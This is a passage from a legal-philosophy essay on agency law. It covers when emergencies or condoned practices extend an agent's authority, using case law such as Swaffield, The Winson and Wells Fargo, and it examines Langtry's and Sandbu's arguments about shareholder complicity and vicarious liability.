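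Some exclusions give way more easily than others. If a lorry's refrigeration fails with £20,000 of fish on board, the driver may pay a cold store three times its usual price. The limit on extravagance protects only the owner, who would rather pay than lose the fish. But the driver may not run red lights to save the fish, because that would endanger people who have nothing to gain.

In the case of the cold store, we could equally say that the price was not extravagant, given what the owner stood to lose. A speed limit, by contrast, does not depend on what the driver is carrying, though the law sometimes excuses people who break it. English courts allow a defence of "duress of circumstances" to drivers who reasonably fear that someone will otherwise die or suffer serious injury. In *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified man drove because his wife was threatening to kill herself unless he took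 her son to work, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction. This defence concerns the driver's own guilt, whether or not he was driving for someone else.

### Justified, authorised, or done for the principal

A driver can be right to speed without her principal having authorised it, because whether she was justified depends on the reasons for and against speeding, not on what the principal granted. An act can be justified, authorised in Langtry's narrow sense, or done on the principal's behalf without being either of the others.

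Beryl is delivering Alice's curtains when she finds a badly injured cyclist and drives him to hospital well above the speed limit. She is justified, but Alice did not authorise the drive and Beryl is not making it for Alice.

A farmer tells his farmhand to open a sluice if the river rises. Opening it would save a barn full of hay but drown the neighbour's sheep. When the river rises a year later, the farmhand has forgotten the instruction, but he opens the sluice because he hates the neighbour. The farmer authorised exactly this act, but the farmhand did not do it on the farmer's behalf, and saving some hay does not justify drowning the sheep.

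The blunder by the lawyer's assistant in Langtry's example was done on Alice's behalf, though she never authorised the disclosure and nothing justified it.

### The driver and the medicine

Alice has severe asthma and asks Beryl to collect her new inhaler some time that afternoon. While Beryl is driving back, a neighbour rings to say that Alice is struggling to breathe and that the ambulance will take forty minutes. Beryl could be there in ten minutes at the speed limit, or in seven if she breaks it.

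Before the call, Beryl had no more reason to speed than if she were delivering a parcel of curtains. After the call, if those three minutes matter, speeding is necessary to do what Alice needs, so by Langtry's rule Alice has authorised it. Alice has not authorised driving along a crowded pavement, because no decent person would ask others to run that risk for her.

If Alice can still talk, Beryl should ask her, provided this causes no dangerous delay. Alice might say that she has found an old inhaler in a drawer, which ends the emergency. Or she might tell Beryl not to speed, whatever happens. Beryl might still be justified in speeding to save Alice's life, but she could no longer claim to be acting on Alice's behalf.

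If Alice has lost consciousness, Beryl remains her agent. Under section 3.08 of the American Law Institute's Third *Restatement*, a principal's incapacity ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. Beryl has to rely on what she can reasonably infer.

The person in danger can be someone other than the principal. If Alice is a pharmacist and Beryl is taking the inhaler to a customer, Mr Osei, getting it to him in time is the job Alice gave her, so Beryl speeds on Alice's behalf. If Mr Osei is instead a passer-by who collapses while Beryl is delivering curtains, she acts for herself in helping him, as she did when she helped the cyclist.

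Alice may also have caused the urgency herself. Perhaps she knew on Monday that Mr Osei would run out of medicine on Thursday, forgot about it, and sent Beryl out with minutes to spare. He needs the inhaler just as badly, so Beryl has the same reasons to hurry. But Alice is to blame for the extra danger on the road, and she cannot use an emergency she created as an excuse. If her lateness threatened only a sale, it would give Beryl no authority to speed. If she sends Beryl out late every Thursday, the rush is part of how she runs her pharmacy rather than an emergency.

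### Emergency authority in American law

Section 47 of the Second *Restatement* covers unforeseen situations that the grant of authority does not provide for. If the agent cannot practicably reach the principal, the agent has authority to do what he reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the principal. *Chapter 21 Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, from a business-law textbook, gives much the same rule. In its example of ordinary authority, a hotel manager may reorder stationery but not rename the hotel. If a storm tore off the roof and the owner could not be reached, the manager could presumably also hire roofers.

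*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a similar rule that lets an agent appoint a subagent in an emergency when the agent can't feasibly contact the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. Under this rule, Beryl could send the inhaler by taxi if her car broke down and she couldn't reach her principal.

Montana goes further in the Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013), which lets an agent disobey when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is not enough time to communicate with the principal. The rule is reasonable for most instructions, since people usually give them with ordinary days in mind. It is less suitable for a ban that the principal meant to apply in emergencies. If a medical courier firm tells its drivers never to speed, whatever they are carrying, it has already considered urgent deliveries and decided against speeding.

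Courts have also had to decide whether an obstacle ends an agent's authority or enlarges it. In *Bartlett v. Sparkman*, a Missouri case from 1888, a man sent a messenger to fetch a Dr McCowen for his sick wife. The messenger could not get McCowen and had to either ride fourteen miles back for instructions or find another doctor. He engaged another doctor, and the appeal court thought the emergency gave him authority to do so. The purpose of the errand was to get a doctor, and the husband had named McCowen only as a way to do that. The court added that when the second doctor arrived, the husband did not deny having sent for him, but said the trouble was over.

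Although section 47 mentions only loss to the principal, courts have also considered the needs of other people. The Louisiana Court of Appeal (1936) held that an employee with no general authority to arrange medical care could still commit his employer to paying for an injured person's urgent treatment.

In all these cases the agent spent the principal's money, or committed the principal to spending it, on something lawful. The cases are good evidence that an emergency can override a spending limit or a specific instruction. They give much weaker support to Langtry's suggestion that an emergency can give the agent authority to use an illegal method. That suggestion has to rest on the moral argument about what a decent principal would want.

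### A horse and a cargo of wheat

English courts are more suspicious of people who help without being asked. In 1886 Lord Justice Bowen wrote that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". But English courts recognise an "agency of necessity", which lets one person bind another without permission in an emergency. An Australian textbook from Thomson Reuters gives four conditions. Someone must have entrusted property to the person who acts, there must be a commercial need for the action or expense, it must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult to contact the owner, and the person must act in good faith in the owner's interest.

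The textbook's example is *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874). Swaffield sent a horse by rail to Sandy. It arrived late at night with nobody to meet it, so the railway company put it in a livery stable. Swaffield did not collect it the next morning, and would give instructions only if the company accepted full responsibility for storing and delivering it. After four months the company took the horse to his farm and successfully sued him for the stable's charges.

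However, the case does not meet the textbook's own conditions, since the company could contact Swaffield throughout. Lord Sumption pointed out in the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012) that there was "no emergency and no agency" in Swaffield's case. The company still had the horse after the contract to carry it ended, and had a legal duty to take reasonable care of it. Swaffield had to pay because it would have been unjust to impose that duty on the company without letting it recover the cost.

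Lawyers have misread *The Winson* in a similar way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites it for agency of necessity, but Lord Sumption said that it was not a decision about that doctrine. In the House of Lords case, *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981), a ship carrying wheat to India ran onto a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975. Salvors took 15,429 tonnes of the wheat to Manila and paid to store it under cover to keep it from spoiling. The owner of the wheat refused to pay $110,982 of the storage costs.

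The owner argued that the salvors were not its agents of necessity because they could have contacted it at any time. Lord Diplock replied that contact had to be impossible only when someone tried to bind the owner to a contract with a third party, and the salvors had hired the storage in their own names. Like the railway company, they had a duty to look after someone else's property and could recover the reasonable cost of doing so. The owner's failure to give instructions was enough for them to recover, even though they could have reached it.

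In *The Choko Star* (1990), by contrast, a ship's master tried to bind both the shipowners and the cargo owners to a contract with salvors after his ship stuck on a river bed in Argentina. The Court of Appeal held that the cargo owners were not bound, because the master could commit them without permission only out of necessity, and he could have asked them first.

Under the English cases, the power to act for someone is therefore separate from the right to recover expenses. Swaffield could owe the railway company the cost of stabling his horse even if the company had not acted on his behalf.

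### Does an emergency create authority without agreement?

Garcia-Godinez says in a note that acting by proxy requires agreement, but that necessity or emergency can create other legal relationships without it. On this view, an emergency might give Beryl new duties toward Alice, but it could not authorise her to do anything Alice had not agreed to.

This is convincing when the person who acts is a stranger. *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* notes that the doctrine can operate without the principal's knowledge or will and does not strictly require an earlier relationship. If a passing farmer had rescued Swaffield's horse from the road, a court might still have called the farmer his agent, but Swaffield would not have appointed him to do anything. Langtry would say that the farmer acted on Swaffield's behalf only in the loose sense that Langtry's account sets aside.

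Unlike the farmer, Beryl already has an agreement with Alice, and the emergency affects how she should interpret it. Alice asked her to bring an inhaler, and a reasonable listener would understand that request differently once Alice could not breathe. Most cases are probably more like Beryl's. According to legalguide.ie's *Types of Agency*, strangers rarely become agents of necessity, and the doctrine usually extends an existing relationship.

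Leow argues in *Clarifying mutual consent's role in agency law* that a principal can confer authority on an agent who has not consented to receive it. This does not answer Garcia-Godinez's objection about emergencies, because the missing consent there is usually the principal's. Beryl's authority has to come from what Alice asked her to do.

### When an emergency ends the errand

An unexpected event can also take authority away, under the changed-circumstances rule in section 3.09 of the Third *Restatement*. That rule relies on the same kind of inference about the principal's wishes that extends authority in an emergency, and one event can have both effects.

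A farmer sends a driver to sell forty cattle at a market, and on the way the driver hears that the market has closed because of an outbreak of disease. He should conclude that the farmer no longer wants the cattle taken there, and he therefore loses his authority to take them. But they still need water and somewhere to stand, so if he cannot reach the farmer, he gains the authority to rent a field for the night.

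Emergency authority should end when the danger does. In *A. V. Wills & Sons v. Irby* (1923), a foreman hired an undertaker after an accident killed a worker. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that the employer did not have to pay the undertaker, because the emergency rule did not apply once the worker was dead. If the worker had been injured and the employer far away, the foreman could have called a doctor at the employer's expense.

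### Who pays for a false alarm

Alice's neighbour may have been wrong, and Alice may only have been coughing on a crumb. If Beryl's car broke down and she paid £90 for a taxi, Alice should still repay her, because Beryl had no reason to doubt the call and no time to check. Section 47 requires only a reasonable belief that the action is necessary. This rule also benefits Alice, since an agent who feared having to pay for every false alarm might wait too long in a real emergency.

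If Beryl sped and hit a parked car, the parked car's owner should not have to pay for the damage, even if the emergency was real. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their steamship tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage.

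The same reasoning suggests that Alice, or her insurer, should pay for the parked car. If a reasonable belief in an emergency is enough to lift the exclusion, Beryl was still acting on Alice's behalf when she sped. None of the three people involved deserves blame. Charging Alice seems hard on her, since she only coughed, but the alternatives are to charge Beryl, who was trying to save Alice's life, or the car's owner, who had no part in it.

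Beryl should pay if her mistake was unreasonable, for instance if she could have rung Alice in ten seconds and did not bother. She needs better evidence when her driving puts other people in more danger. A neighbour's call might be enough to justify driving at forty miles an hour on an empty road with a limit of thirty, but not at sixty past a school. If Alice caused the mistake, because she often claims to be dying so that people will hurry, she should pay for the damage and take the blame as well.

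## Condoned practices in organisations, and shareholders who object

A condoned practice can lift an exclusion, but this usually takes years, whereas an emergency can do it within minutes. Suppose a letting agency's handbook forbids staff to charge departing tenants for cleaning that nobody has done. Several branches do it anyway. The directors read the complaints and can see that the agency takes in far more for cleaning than it pays its cleaners, but they do nothing for three years. The rule is still in the handbook, but a clerk who has watched all this has little reason to think the directors want anyone to obey it.

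Agents infer what a principal wants from her conduct as well as her words. In *Bronson v. Chappell* (1871), a case about mortgage payments to a man who then went bankrupt, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a principal's acquiescence in an agent's acts helps to set "the limits of the authority conferred".

In *The Ethics of Shareholding*, Langtry applies this idea to boards of directors. He thinks a board removes the limits on its employees' authority if it takes no action for a long time against known breaches of the standards it claims to hold, or if it "negligently and obviously" fails to check whether employees comply. He adds that this does not mean the board has authorised all their misconduct, although they carry it out on the company's behalf.

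The distinction follows from Langtry's treatment of optional means. The letting agency's directors never decided to cheat the tenant of flat 9. They left open how to raise money, and a clerk chose to cheat her, much as Beryl chose the Jaguar. If the directors had set an income target that a branch could reach only through false charges, then under Langtry's rule for necessary means they would have authorised the charges as well.

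### Knowledge, or an obvious failure to look

Courts usually require the principal to know something about the conduct. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937), Holman, a local insurance agent, told a wholesaler that it was insured from that day against theft by its new collector. The collector worked for a week, then vanished with several hundred dollars and the company car. Holman had no authority to give this kind of cover, but said he had been doing so for ten years. The court found hardly any evidence that the insurer's general agent had known about the practice, and held that nobody can acquiesce in conduct without some knowledge of it.

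Langtry's second kind of board, which fails to monitor, may know nothing. He doesn't explain why the failure has to be obvious, but it matters because an obvious failure gives staff a reason to think that the rule has lapsed. The letting agency's clerks have that reason if everyone in the branches knows that head office throws tenants' complaints away unopened. If the directors quietly stop reading the audit reports, they are careless, but the clerks will go on assuming that someone reads them.

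Even an obvious lack of checks may be very weak evidence that a principal tolerates a practice. A shop owner who installs no cameras has not given staff permission to steal. The evidence is stronger when a principal who cared would have checked, as when the agency examines every taxi receipt but never asks about the cleaning money.

The New York State Bar Association (2020) states that authority can arise from conduct that the principal "knows or should know" will indicate to the agent that he should act. The quoted phrase concerns how her own conduct will appear to the agent. She may be fully aware of what the agent is doing, so the phrase does not establish that carelessness is enough to create authority.

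Directors can condone a practice without approving of it. They may dislike the false charges but let them continue because they think stopping them would cost too much. A clerk can then reasonably conclude that the directors will tolerate the charges, and the directors' dislike of them makes no difference to the tenants.

### How many times, and whose tolerance

Under section 43 of the American Law Institute's Second *Restatement*, a principal's acquiescence in "a series of acts" indicates authority to perform similar acts in future. The Arkansas Supreme Court quoted the same wording from the first edition. In Holman's case the evidence showed only one occasion when the general agent had known of such cover, which was after the theft and involved a different insurer. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which an insurer had known for years that its agent was making policies effective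 from the day of application.

In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court case *Brientnall v. Peters* (1934), a lender admitted that "in some cases" she had accepted loan repayments made through a man named Hetrick. The court thought this was not enough to show that he had authority to collect them.

No fixed number of tolerated incidents would suit every case. If a director reads a full report of a bribe, congratulates the employee who paid it and closes the file, the rest of the sales team may infer more about what is allowed from that than from fifty late lunches that nobody mentioned. An agent also needs stronger evidence before inferring permission to hurt somebody. Section 43 refers to similar acts, so clerks who know that the agency tolerates false cleaning charges cannot infer that they may forge references or let themselves into tenants' flats.

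Langtry writes about boards, but most employees never meet a director and learn what a company wants from their supervisors. In a case from the 1940s, a bank officer named Smethers had seen a statement showing that royalties pledged to the bank were going to someone else. The California Supreme Court treated his knowledge as the bank's, and the bank's silence for more than a year as assent.

But a supervisor is an agent too, and it would be strange if any supervisor could cancel a company's rules by ignoring them. Studniberg (2026) discusses whether Canadian law allows an agent to "self-authorize" in this way while the principal stays passive. If clerks know that their branch manager hides the false charges from head office, they can see that head office has not accepted the charges. But if the company leaves pricing and discipline to her and never asks about either, the clerks can reasonably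 treat her tolerance as the company's.

A harder case is a new clerk who has read the handbook and heard nothing about the practice, but invents a cleaning charge on her first morning. Langtry seems to say that the board has already removed the limit for all its employees. Under the American Law Institute's definition, however, actual authority depends on what the principal has conveyed to this agent, and the agency has conveyed only the handbook to this clerk. She therefore probably acts for herself, although a colleague who knows of the practice and makes the same charge acts for the agency. The tenant she cheated may still have a claim against the agency, since employers are often liable for wrongs they never authorised. The difference would seldom last beyond her first week, because her colleagues would tell her about the practice.

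### Bringing the rule back

The directors may eventually want the rule to apply again. An email quoting the handbook will achieve little if staff have been ignoring the same words for three years. Staff will be more convinced if the agency repays the tenants, stops counting cleaning income towards bonuses and disciplines a manager who has profited from the charges. Even then, the old charges will still have been made on the company's behalf.

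The directors also have to tell agents about new limits on their authority. Garcia-Godinez imagines a company that authorises a spokesperson to talk about a new product and later forbids her to reveal the price. Unaware of the change, she reveals the price. He suggests that the company might avoid liability because she went beyond her amended authority. That seems unfair if nobody told her, and she would fare better under the *Restatement*'s inference-based test.

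A limit on harmful conduct should be easier to restore than to remove, since agents start by assuming that principals respect other people's rights. Once the directors say that the false charges must stop, a clerk's suspicion that they don't mean it is no longer enough to justify charging a tenant for nothing.

### Condoning compared with ratification

DeMott's *Ratification* defines the term as a principal's expression of assent to be bound by an agent's earlier, unauthorised act. If ratification is effective, the law treats the agent as if he had had actual authority all along. Under Section 43, a principal's acquiescence in an act clearly outside the agent's authority indicates that she affirms it, while acquiescence in a series of acts bears on what the agent may do next.

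The two are easy to confuse when a principal says nothing. In the Arkansas Court of Appeals' *Hot Stuff, Inc. v. Kinko's Graphic Corporation, Inc* (1995), Benny Turner, who worked for a restaurant company, ordered about $23,000 worth of programmes for a music festival and charged them to its account. The company's chief executive found out the night before the festival and "didn't give it a second thought". The festival lost money, and about ten days later he objected to the bill.

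The court upheld a judgment against the company. The lead opinion relied on Turner's authority and cited the first part of section 43. Two other judges relied instead on ratification, because the company had learned of the charge and kept the programmes to sell anyway. On their view, the company had to pay for this order, but Turner could not assume he was allowed to place another like it the following August. He could have assumed so if the company had paid for such orders every year without complaint.

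Judges disagree about how much a principal must know to ratify an agent's act. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model American jury instruction, requires a conscious decision to approve the act and full knowledge of the relevant events. But *Ocean Acc. & Guarantee Corp., Ltd., v. Denner* allows a court to presume ratification from long silence when the principal "knew or should have known" what the agent had done.

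Ratification can authorise an act retroactively in law, but not in morality. If the letting agency's directors first learn of a false charge in June and decide to keep the money, they wrong the tenant themselves, but the clerk still had no authority from them to make the charge in May. By keeping the money, however, they may signal to the clerk that she can make similar charges in July.

### Corporate culture in Australian criminal law

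Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code comes close to turning Langtry's claim into law. Many crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to find in a company. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* explains that the law must attribute that state of mind to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. Mondaq's *Elements of a criminal offence* adds that they can also prove it by showing that the company's corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law.

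The Code defines corporate culture broadly enough to include a practice in only one part of a company. Under the Code, it also matters whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected that a senior manager would have permitted it, which is very similar to asking what an agent could infer. The provision about tolerance would cover the letting agency's directors. A board that never tried to build a law-abiding culture could also fall under the Code, even if its employees inferred nothing from its inaction, and in that respect the Code goes further than Langtry. It also uses the word "authorised" more freely than Langtry, who would say only that the employees committed the offence on the company's behalf.

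Prosecutors have made little use of the provisions on culture. The Legal 500's *Australia White Collar* (2025) still presents section 12.3 as current law, but according to Mondaq it can be "extremely difficult" to attribute a guilty state of mind to a company under the Code. The government asked for a review in 2019, and the terms of reference in the Australian Law Reform Commission's report (2020) mention the scheme's complexity. By then, several bank scandals had drawn attention to corporate culture. *'Corporate Culture' Is the 'New Black'* (Comino, 2021) discusses one of them, the 2017 scandal over money-laundering controls at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Kerr's *Caught in the Act* describes an effective criminal response to misconduct by banks as "largely missing".

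According to Best Lawyers, Parliament has made it an offence since September 2024 for a company to fail to prevent an associate from bribing a foreign official. Prosecutors no longer have to show that anyone at the company tolerated the bribe, which makes convictions easier. The change also moves the law away from authority and towards a duty to take precautions.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

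Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, pressed its branch staff to sell every customer as many products as possible. In February 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, and accepted a statement of facts prepared with the US Department of Justice. Between 2002 and 2016, thousands of employees had provided millions of accounts and other products without customers' consent or under false pretences. Some forged signatures, and some changed customers' contact details so the customers would not find out.

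Top managers in the branch-banking division knew about these practices as early as 2002. In 2004 an internal investigator described them as a "growing plague". The managers also knew that the sales targets were making the problem worse, but they kept the targets.

The bank's rules forbade all this, and the bank enforced them against junior staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, recorded in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 employees for improper sales practices. These dismissals are the best evidence that the limit still stood, because a clerk who had seen a colleague fired for forging a signature could hardly think she was allowed to do the same.

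But she could also see that her managers wanted numbers that many branches could not reach honestly, and did not lower the targets when people cheated. If a company punishes only those it catches and rewards everyone else for the same results, its staff have more reason to avoid getting caught than to be honest. The division's leaders seem to have condoned the practice, at least in the branches where staff understood this. Langtry's distinction fits these branches well, since nobody at the top chose which customers to cheat.

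The board's position is less clear. An investigation for the bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that managers first told the board in 2014 that sales practices were a notable risk. In 2015 a board committee believed that about 230 employees had lost their jobs over these practices, when the number was in the thousands. In 2018 the Federal Reserve told the directors that the board's oversight had fallen short of its expectations. The board had been careless, but branch staff probably knew very little about what it monitored. Langtry's test of an obvious failure is therefore hard to apply to the directors, and the argument that the bank condoned the practice rests mainly on the managers it had entrusted with its branches.

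Another difficulty is that many of the employees were also cheating the bank, which paid them bonuses for what were meant to be real sales. In its order, the regulator put the fees from about 1.5 million possibly unauthorised deposit accounts at only around $2 million. The UK Supreme Court held in *Philipp* that an agent's authority does not ordinarily cover defrauding the principal. However, managers who knew the figures included false accounts were not deceived by them. The bank also used its sales figures to impress investors, so the false accounts were useful to it even when they earned no fees.

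### Langtry's argument against buying the shares

Someone who bought Wells Fargo shares in 2012 probably knew nothing of this, while someone who bought them in late 2016 could read about it in any newspaper. Langtry's argument is addressed mainly to buyers of the second kind, who know that a company persistently does wrong and own too little of it to make it stop. It has four steps:

1. In general, it is wrong to allow a sustained series of wrongs to be carried out on your behalf if you can prevent this without violating the rights of the people who commit them.
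2. The broad pattern of a company's activities, where it serves the company's mission and fits its actual policy, is produced and sustained on behalf of each shareholder.
3. A small investor cannot stop the wrongs, but can prevent them from being done on her behalf. The only way to do this is not to buy the shares.
4. So it is permissible to buy shares in such a company only if you are able and willing to prevent the misconduct.

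The first step assumes that it matters who is party to a wrong, even when staying out would change nothing for the victims. Langtry allows exceptions, such as when refusing would be very costly, or when someone buys a large holding to reform the company.

A manager's authority to sign contracts for a company comes from the board, through the chief executive. Langtry argues that the board's authority comes in turn from the shareholders, who elect the directors and can remove them. He argues that it cannot come only from a majority of shareholders, just as a court's decision carries the authority of the whole court and not only of the judges who agreed with it. He concludes that each shareholder authorises the board, on condition that the others do so too. Garcia-Godinez likewise treats shareholders as principals who act through boards.

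Few people who buy shares think they are appointing anybody. Langtry replies that they can do so without thinking about it, as people accept the fine print of a contract. His claim concerns the general pattern of conduct, which the board sustains, and he doesn't claim that a clerk who invents a cleaning charge is acting for each shareholder.

Langtry extends the argument to people who invest through other companies. Suppose Sarah is considering buying shares in Grubstake, which owns a small part of a badly behaved firm called Finkcorp. If Grubstake's investment in Finkcorp was an isolated mistake, Sarah need not worry. But if Grubstake's policy foreseeably leads it to invest in many such firms, he thinks she should not buy, even if Grubstake chooses them purely on financial grounds. The same reasoning would apply to many ordinary investment funds.

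### The shareholder who writes to the board

Langtry considers a shareholder who wants to keep her shares without being to blame for the company's wrongdoing. She writes to the board that her authorisation excludes any broad pattern of wrongdoing, and she also investigates the company and sends the directors her criticisms. On his strict reading of the letter, the board loses its authority once it allows the wrongdoing, so she would then own shares without authorising the board. But he has already argued that every shareholder authorises the board, so he concludes that nobody can impose such a condition.

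This is hard to reconcile with the case of the speeding messenger. Alice said nothing about speeding, and an unstated exclusion may still have protected her. The shareholder takes the trouble to put her exclusion in writing, yet she ends up as complicit as a shareholder who has never read an annual report.

One explanation is that shares come with standard terms. A new member of a tennis club cannot exempt herself from the rules by writing to the committee, and perhaps a shareholder cannot vary what she grants the board either. But Langtry gives no reason why the standard grant to a board should lack the usual exclusion of illegal and immoral means. If the grant does exclude them, the letter is unnecessary, and silent shareholders have the same protection as the one who wrote it. The second step of his argument would then fail whenever the company's activities were wrong.

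That step holds only if something cancels the exclusion. The board can lift limits on its employees by tolerating what they do, but it cannot lift the limits on its own authority by ignoring them, because only its principals can do that. Shareholders who know about the wrongdoing and re-elect the same directors every year may well have condoned it, but the woman who wrote the letter has not. Hobbes thought a protest could matter in such cases. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he advised members of a trading company to have their dissent from its assembly's decisions recorded, since otherwise they might have to answer for other people's debts and crimes.

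The more moderate reading of such exclusions, which let the lawyer who had lied once continue to represent her client, also removes the contradiction. The board would still act for the shareholder when it appoints an auditor or pays a dividend, but not when it sustains the wrongdoing, so she would remain a shareholder who authorises the board.

There is a better reason than lapse to doubt her letter. Suppose Alice tells a messenger not to speed, he replies that he always speeds and will do so today, and she hands him the parcel anyway. She has stated her preference, but she has also shown that she would rather he speed than not send the parcel with him. An investor who buys shares in a company that she knows will go on doing wrong is in much the same position, whatever she writes to the board. She could make her exclusion effective by not appointing this agent.

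This supports Langtry's conclusion about people who knowingly buy into persistent wrongdoing. It counts less against a shareholder who bought before the wrongdoing started. She did not know when she bought that the board would ignore her, and she may reasonably spend some time voting against the directors and trying to persuade other shareholders before she sells. If she has failed for several years, her position begins to resemble that of someone who bought knowing about the wrongdoing.

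Langtry offers a weaker conclusion to readers who reject his treatment of the letter. They can say that it is wrong to buy the shares unless you either can and will stop the misconduct or take "active, adequate steps" to distance yourself from it. He doesn't specify what would be adequate, but a letter alone seems too little from someone who buys with full knowledge of the misconduct.

### Enabling, profiting and delegating

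In *Stakeholder Duties* (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2012), Sandbu reaches a similar view of shareholders by asking how they differ from people who lend a company money. In Sandbu's example, a burglar just out of jail needs money for tools. You can lend it to him at interest, or give it to him in return for whatever he steals, minus a reasonable salary for himself. Either way you seem to share responsibility for the burglaries, and Sandbu considers three explanations.

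If you fund burglaries, the obvious reason you share responsibility for them is that you made them possible. This reason does not apply to investors in large companies, because hardly any single investor affects what the company can do. Most also buy their shares from other investors, so the company receives nothing from them. One could reply that investors enable the company as a group, because people buy new shares more readily when they know they can resell them. But Sandbu finds it hard to believe that, as this view implies, the original buyers of BP shares, who gave the company its money, would bear more responsibility for its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico than the people who owned the shares at the time.

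He also doesn't think that profit is enough. Someone can bet on a company's share price and get almost exactly what the shares would pay, without dealing with the company at all. An investor in a burglar alarm maker may also profit from burglaries, but nobody considers her a party to them.

The third explanation, which Sandbu accepts, is that a company acts on its shareholders' behalf. Its founders jointly delegated decisions to a board, and later shareholders take over their position. Shareholders need not know what the board will decide. In an example Sandbu borrows from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, Peter has agreed that his wife Rita will plan their holiday and is committed to going wherever she has chosen. Bondholders have only lent the company money and have delegated nothing. They may still bear some responsibility, but Sandbu thinks it is lighter than the shareholders'.

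Sandbu's account rightly avoids treating each purchase of shares as a fresh appointment, but it does not solve the problem of implicit limits. If Rita pays for the hotel with a stolen credit card, Peter may have committed himself to a week in Lisbon but not to the theft. Sandbu quotes Hobbes's rule about limited commissions and accepts that a manager who represents shareholders may not pursue their interests by means that they may not use themselves. A company's wrongdoing might therefore depart from what its shareholders delegated, unless they had done something to allow it.

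The two accounts also treat powerless investors differently. Sandbu presumes that shareholders are responsible unless something excuses them, and he counts both ignorance and powerlessness as mitigating factors. For Langtry, powerlessness makes buying the shares wrong, since an investor who could reform the company and intends to may buy them. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because being unable to change a company is a reasonable excuse for someone who already owns the shares and cannot easily sell them, but not for someone who can buy different ones.

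Some investors have very little choice. Langtry mentions Australian academics, whose jobs could require them to join a particular pension scheme even if it invested in companies that behaved badly. He thinks the hardship of giving up such a job may excuse them from the duty not to join. He compares them to someone who has to break a promise to attend a wedding because the journey has become dangerous, but who still owes the couple a proper apology. He suggests that the academics may likewise owe some effort to persuade the scheme to screen its investments.

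## When the principal answers for means that were ruled out

The woman whose brother wound back the odometer has a good defence if her request excluded fraud and nothing cancelled the exclusion. In that case he did not commit the fraud on her behalf, so she does not answer for it as his principal. But if he already had two convictions for cheating customers and she knew about them, the buyer could complain that she should never have sent him to sell anything. She could not answer that complaint by saying he had no authority to cheat, because it is about her choice of seller.

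When a principal's instructions rule out an act, she is not responsible for it on the ground that she authorized it. She may still be responsible because she employed the agent, took too little care, foresaw the act or deliberately provoked it. An employer may have to pay for a wrong without being to blame for it, while someone who provokes a killing may be as much to blame as the killer.

### Bans and the limits of a job

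The London General Omnibus Company gave its drivers a card saying they must "not on any account race with or obstruct another ...". One of them drove across the path of a rival company's bus and caused an accident. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the trial judge told the jury that the company was liable if the driver had acted for its purposes, but not if he had acted for a purpose of his own. The jury found against the company, and the appeal judges upheld the verdict.

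If the company meant what the card said, the driver did not obstruct the other bus on its behalf in Langtry's sense. But the court asked whether he was doing his job when he caused the accident, and he was, though badly, because his job was to drive the company's bus. Mr Justice Blackburn contrasted him with a footman who takes charge of the horses because he thinks this will help his master. Driving is not part of a footman's job, so the master would not have to pay for any damage he caused.

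A ban can therefore protect an employer from liability if it defines what the job is. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a bus conductor drove a bus a short distance inside a garage and trapped the claimant between two buses. According to the judgment, his employers had told him many times never to drive. The Court of Appeal held that this instruction defined the sphere of his employment, so the employers did not have to pay. In 1914, Lord Dunedin had already distinguished prohibitions that limit the sphere of a job from those that only concern conduct within it.

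The two are not always easy to tell apart. In *Twine v Bean's Express Ltd* (1946), a van driver gave a man named Twine a lift, which the driver's employer had expressly forbidden, and Twine died when the van ran into a bus. Lord Greene said that the driver was "doing two things at once". Driving the van was part of his job, but giving Twine a lift was not, and the employer was not liable for Twine's death. Presumably the employer would have had to compensate a pedestrian the van hit on the same journey. Langtry's speeding messenger is similar, since she can deliver the message on Alice's behalf without speeding on Alice's behalf.

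Yet in *Rose v Plenty* (1975), the Court of Appeal held a milkman's employer liable after the milkman let children help on his round against orders and one of them was injured. The best explanation is that the child was helping to deliver the employer's milk, whereas Twine only wanted a ride.

### Wrongs that are the opposite of the job

The traditional test of an unauthorised way of doing authorised work suits the bus driver, since blocking a rival is a bad way of driving a bus, but it suits other cases poorly. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused boys in his care, which nobody would describe as a way of looking after them. The House of Lords still held his employers liable because the abuse was so closely connected with his job. As the UK Supreme Court recalled in *BXB*, Lord Millett thought it critical that the warden had not merely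 taken advantage of an opportunity. The school was responsible for the boys' care, and he abused the position it had given him to carry out that responsibility.

*BXB* (2023) sets out the current two-stage test. First, the wrongdoer must be the defendant's employee or in a relationship with the defendant "akin to employment". Second, the wrong must be so closely connected with what he was authorised to do that a court can "fairly and properly" regard it as done in the course of that employment.

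Mark Sewell, an unpaid elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation, raped a friend at his home in 1990. The court held that his position was akin to employment, because the organisation had appointed him and assigned him work that served its aims. But he was not doing an elder's work at the time, and he had abused a close friendship rather than his office. His victim would have ended the friendship earlier if he had not been an elder, but this was not enough to make the organisation liable.

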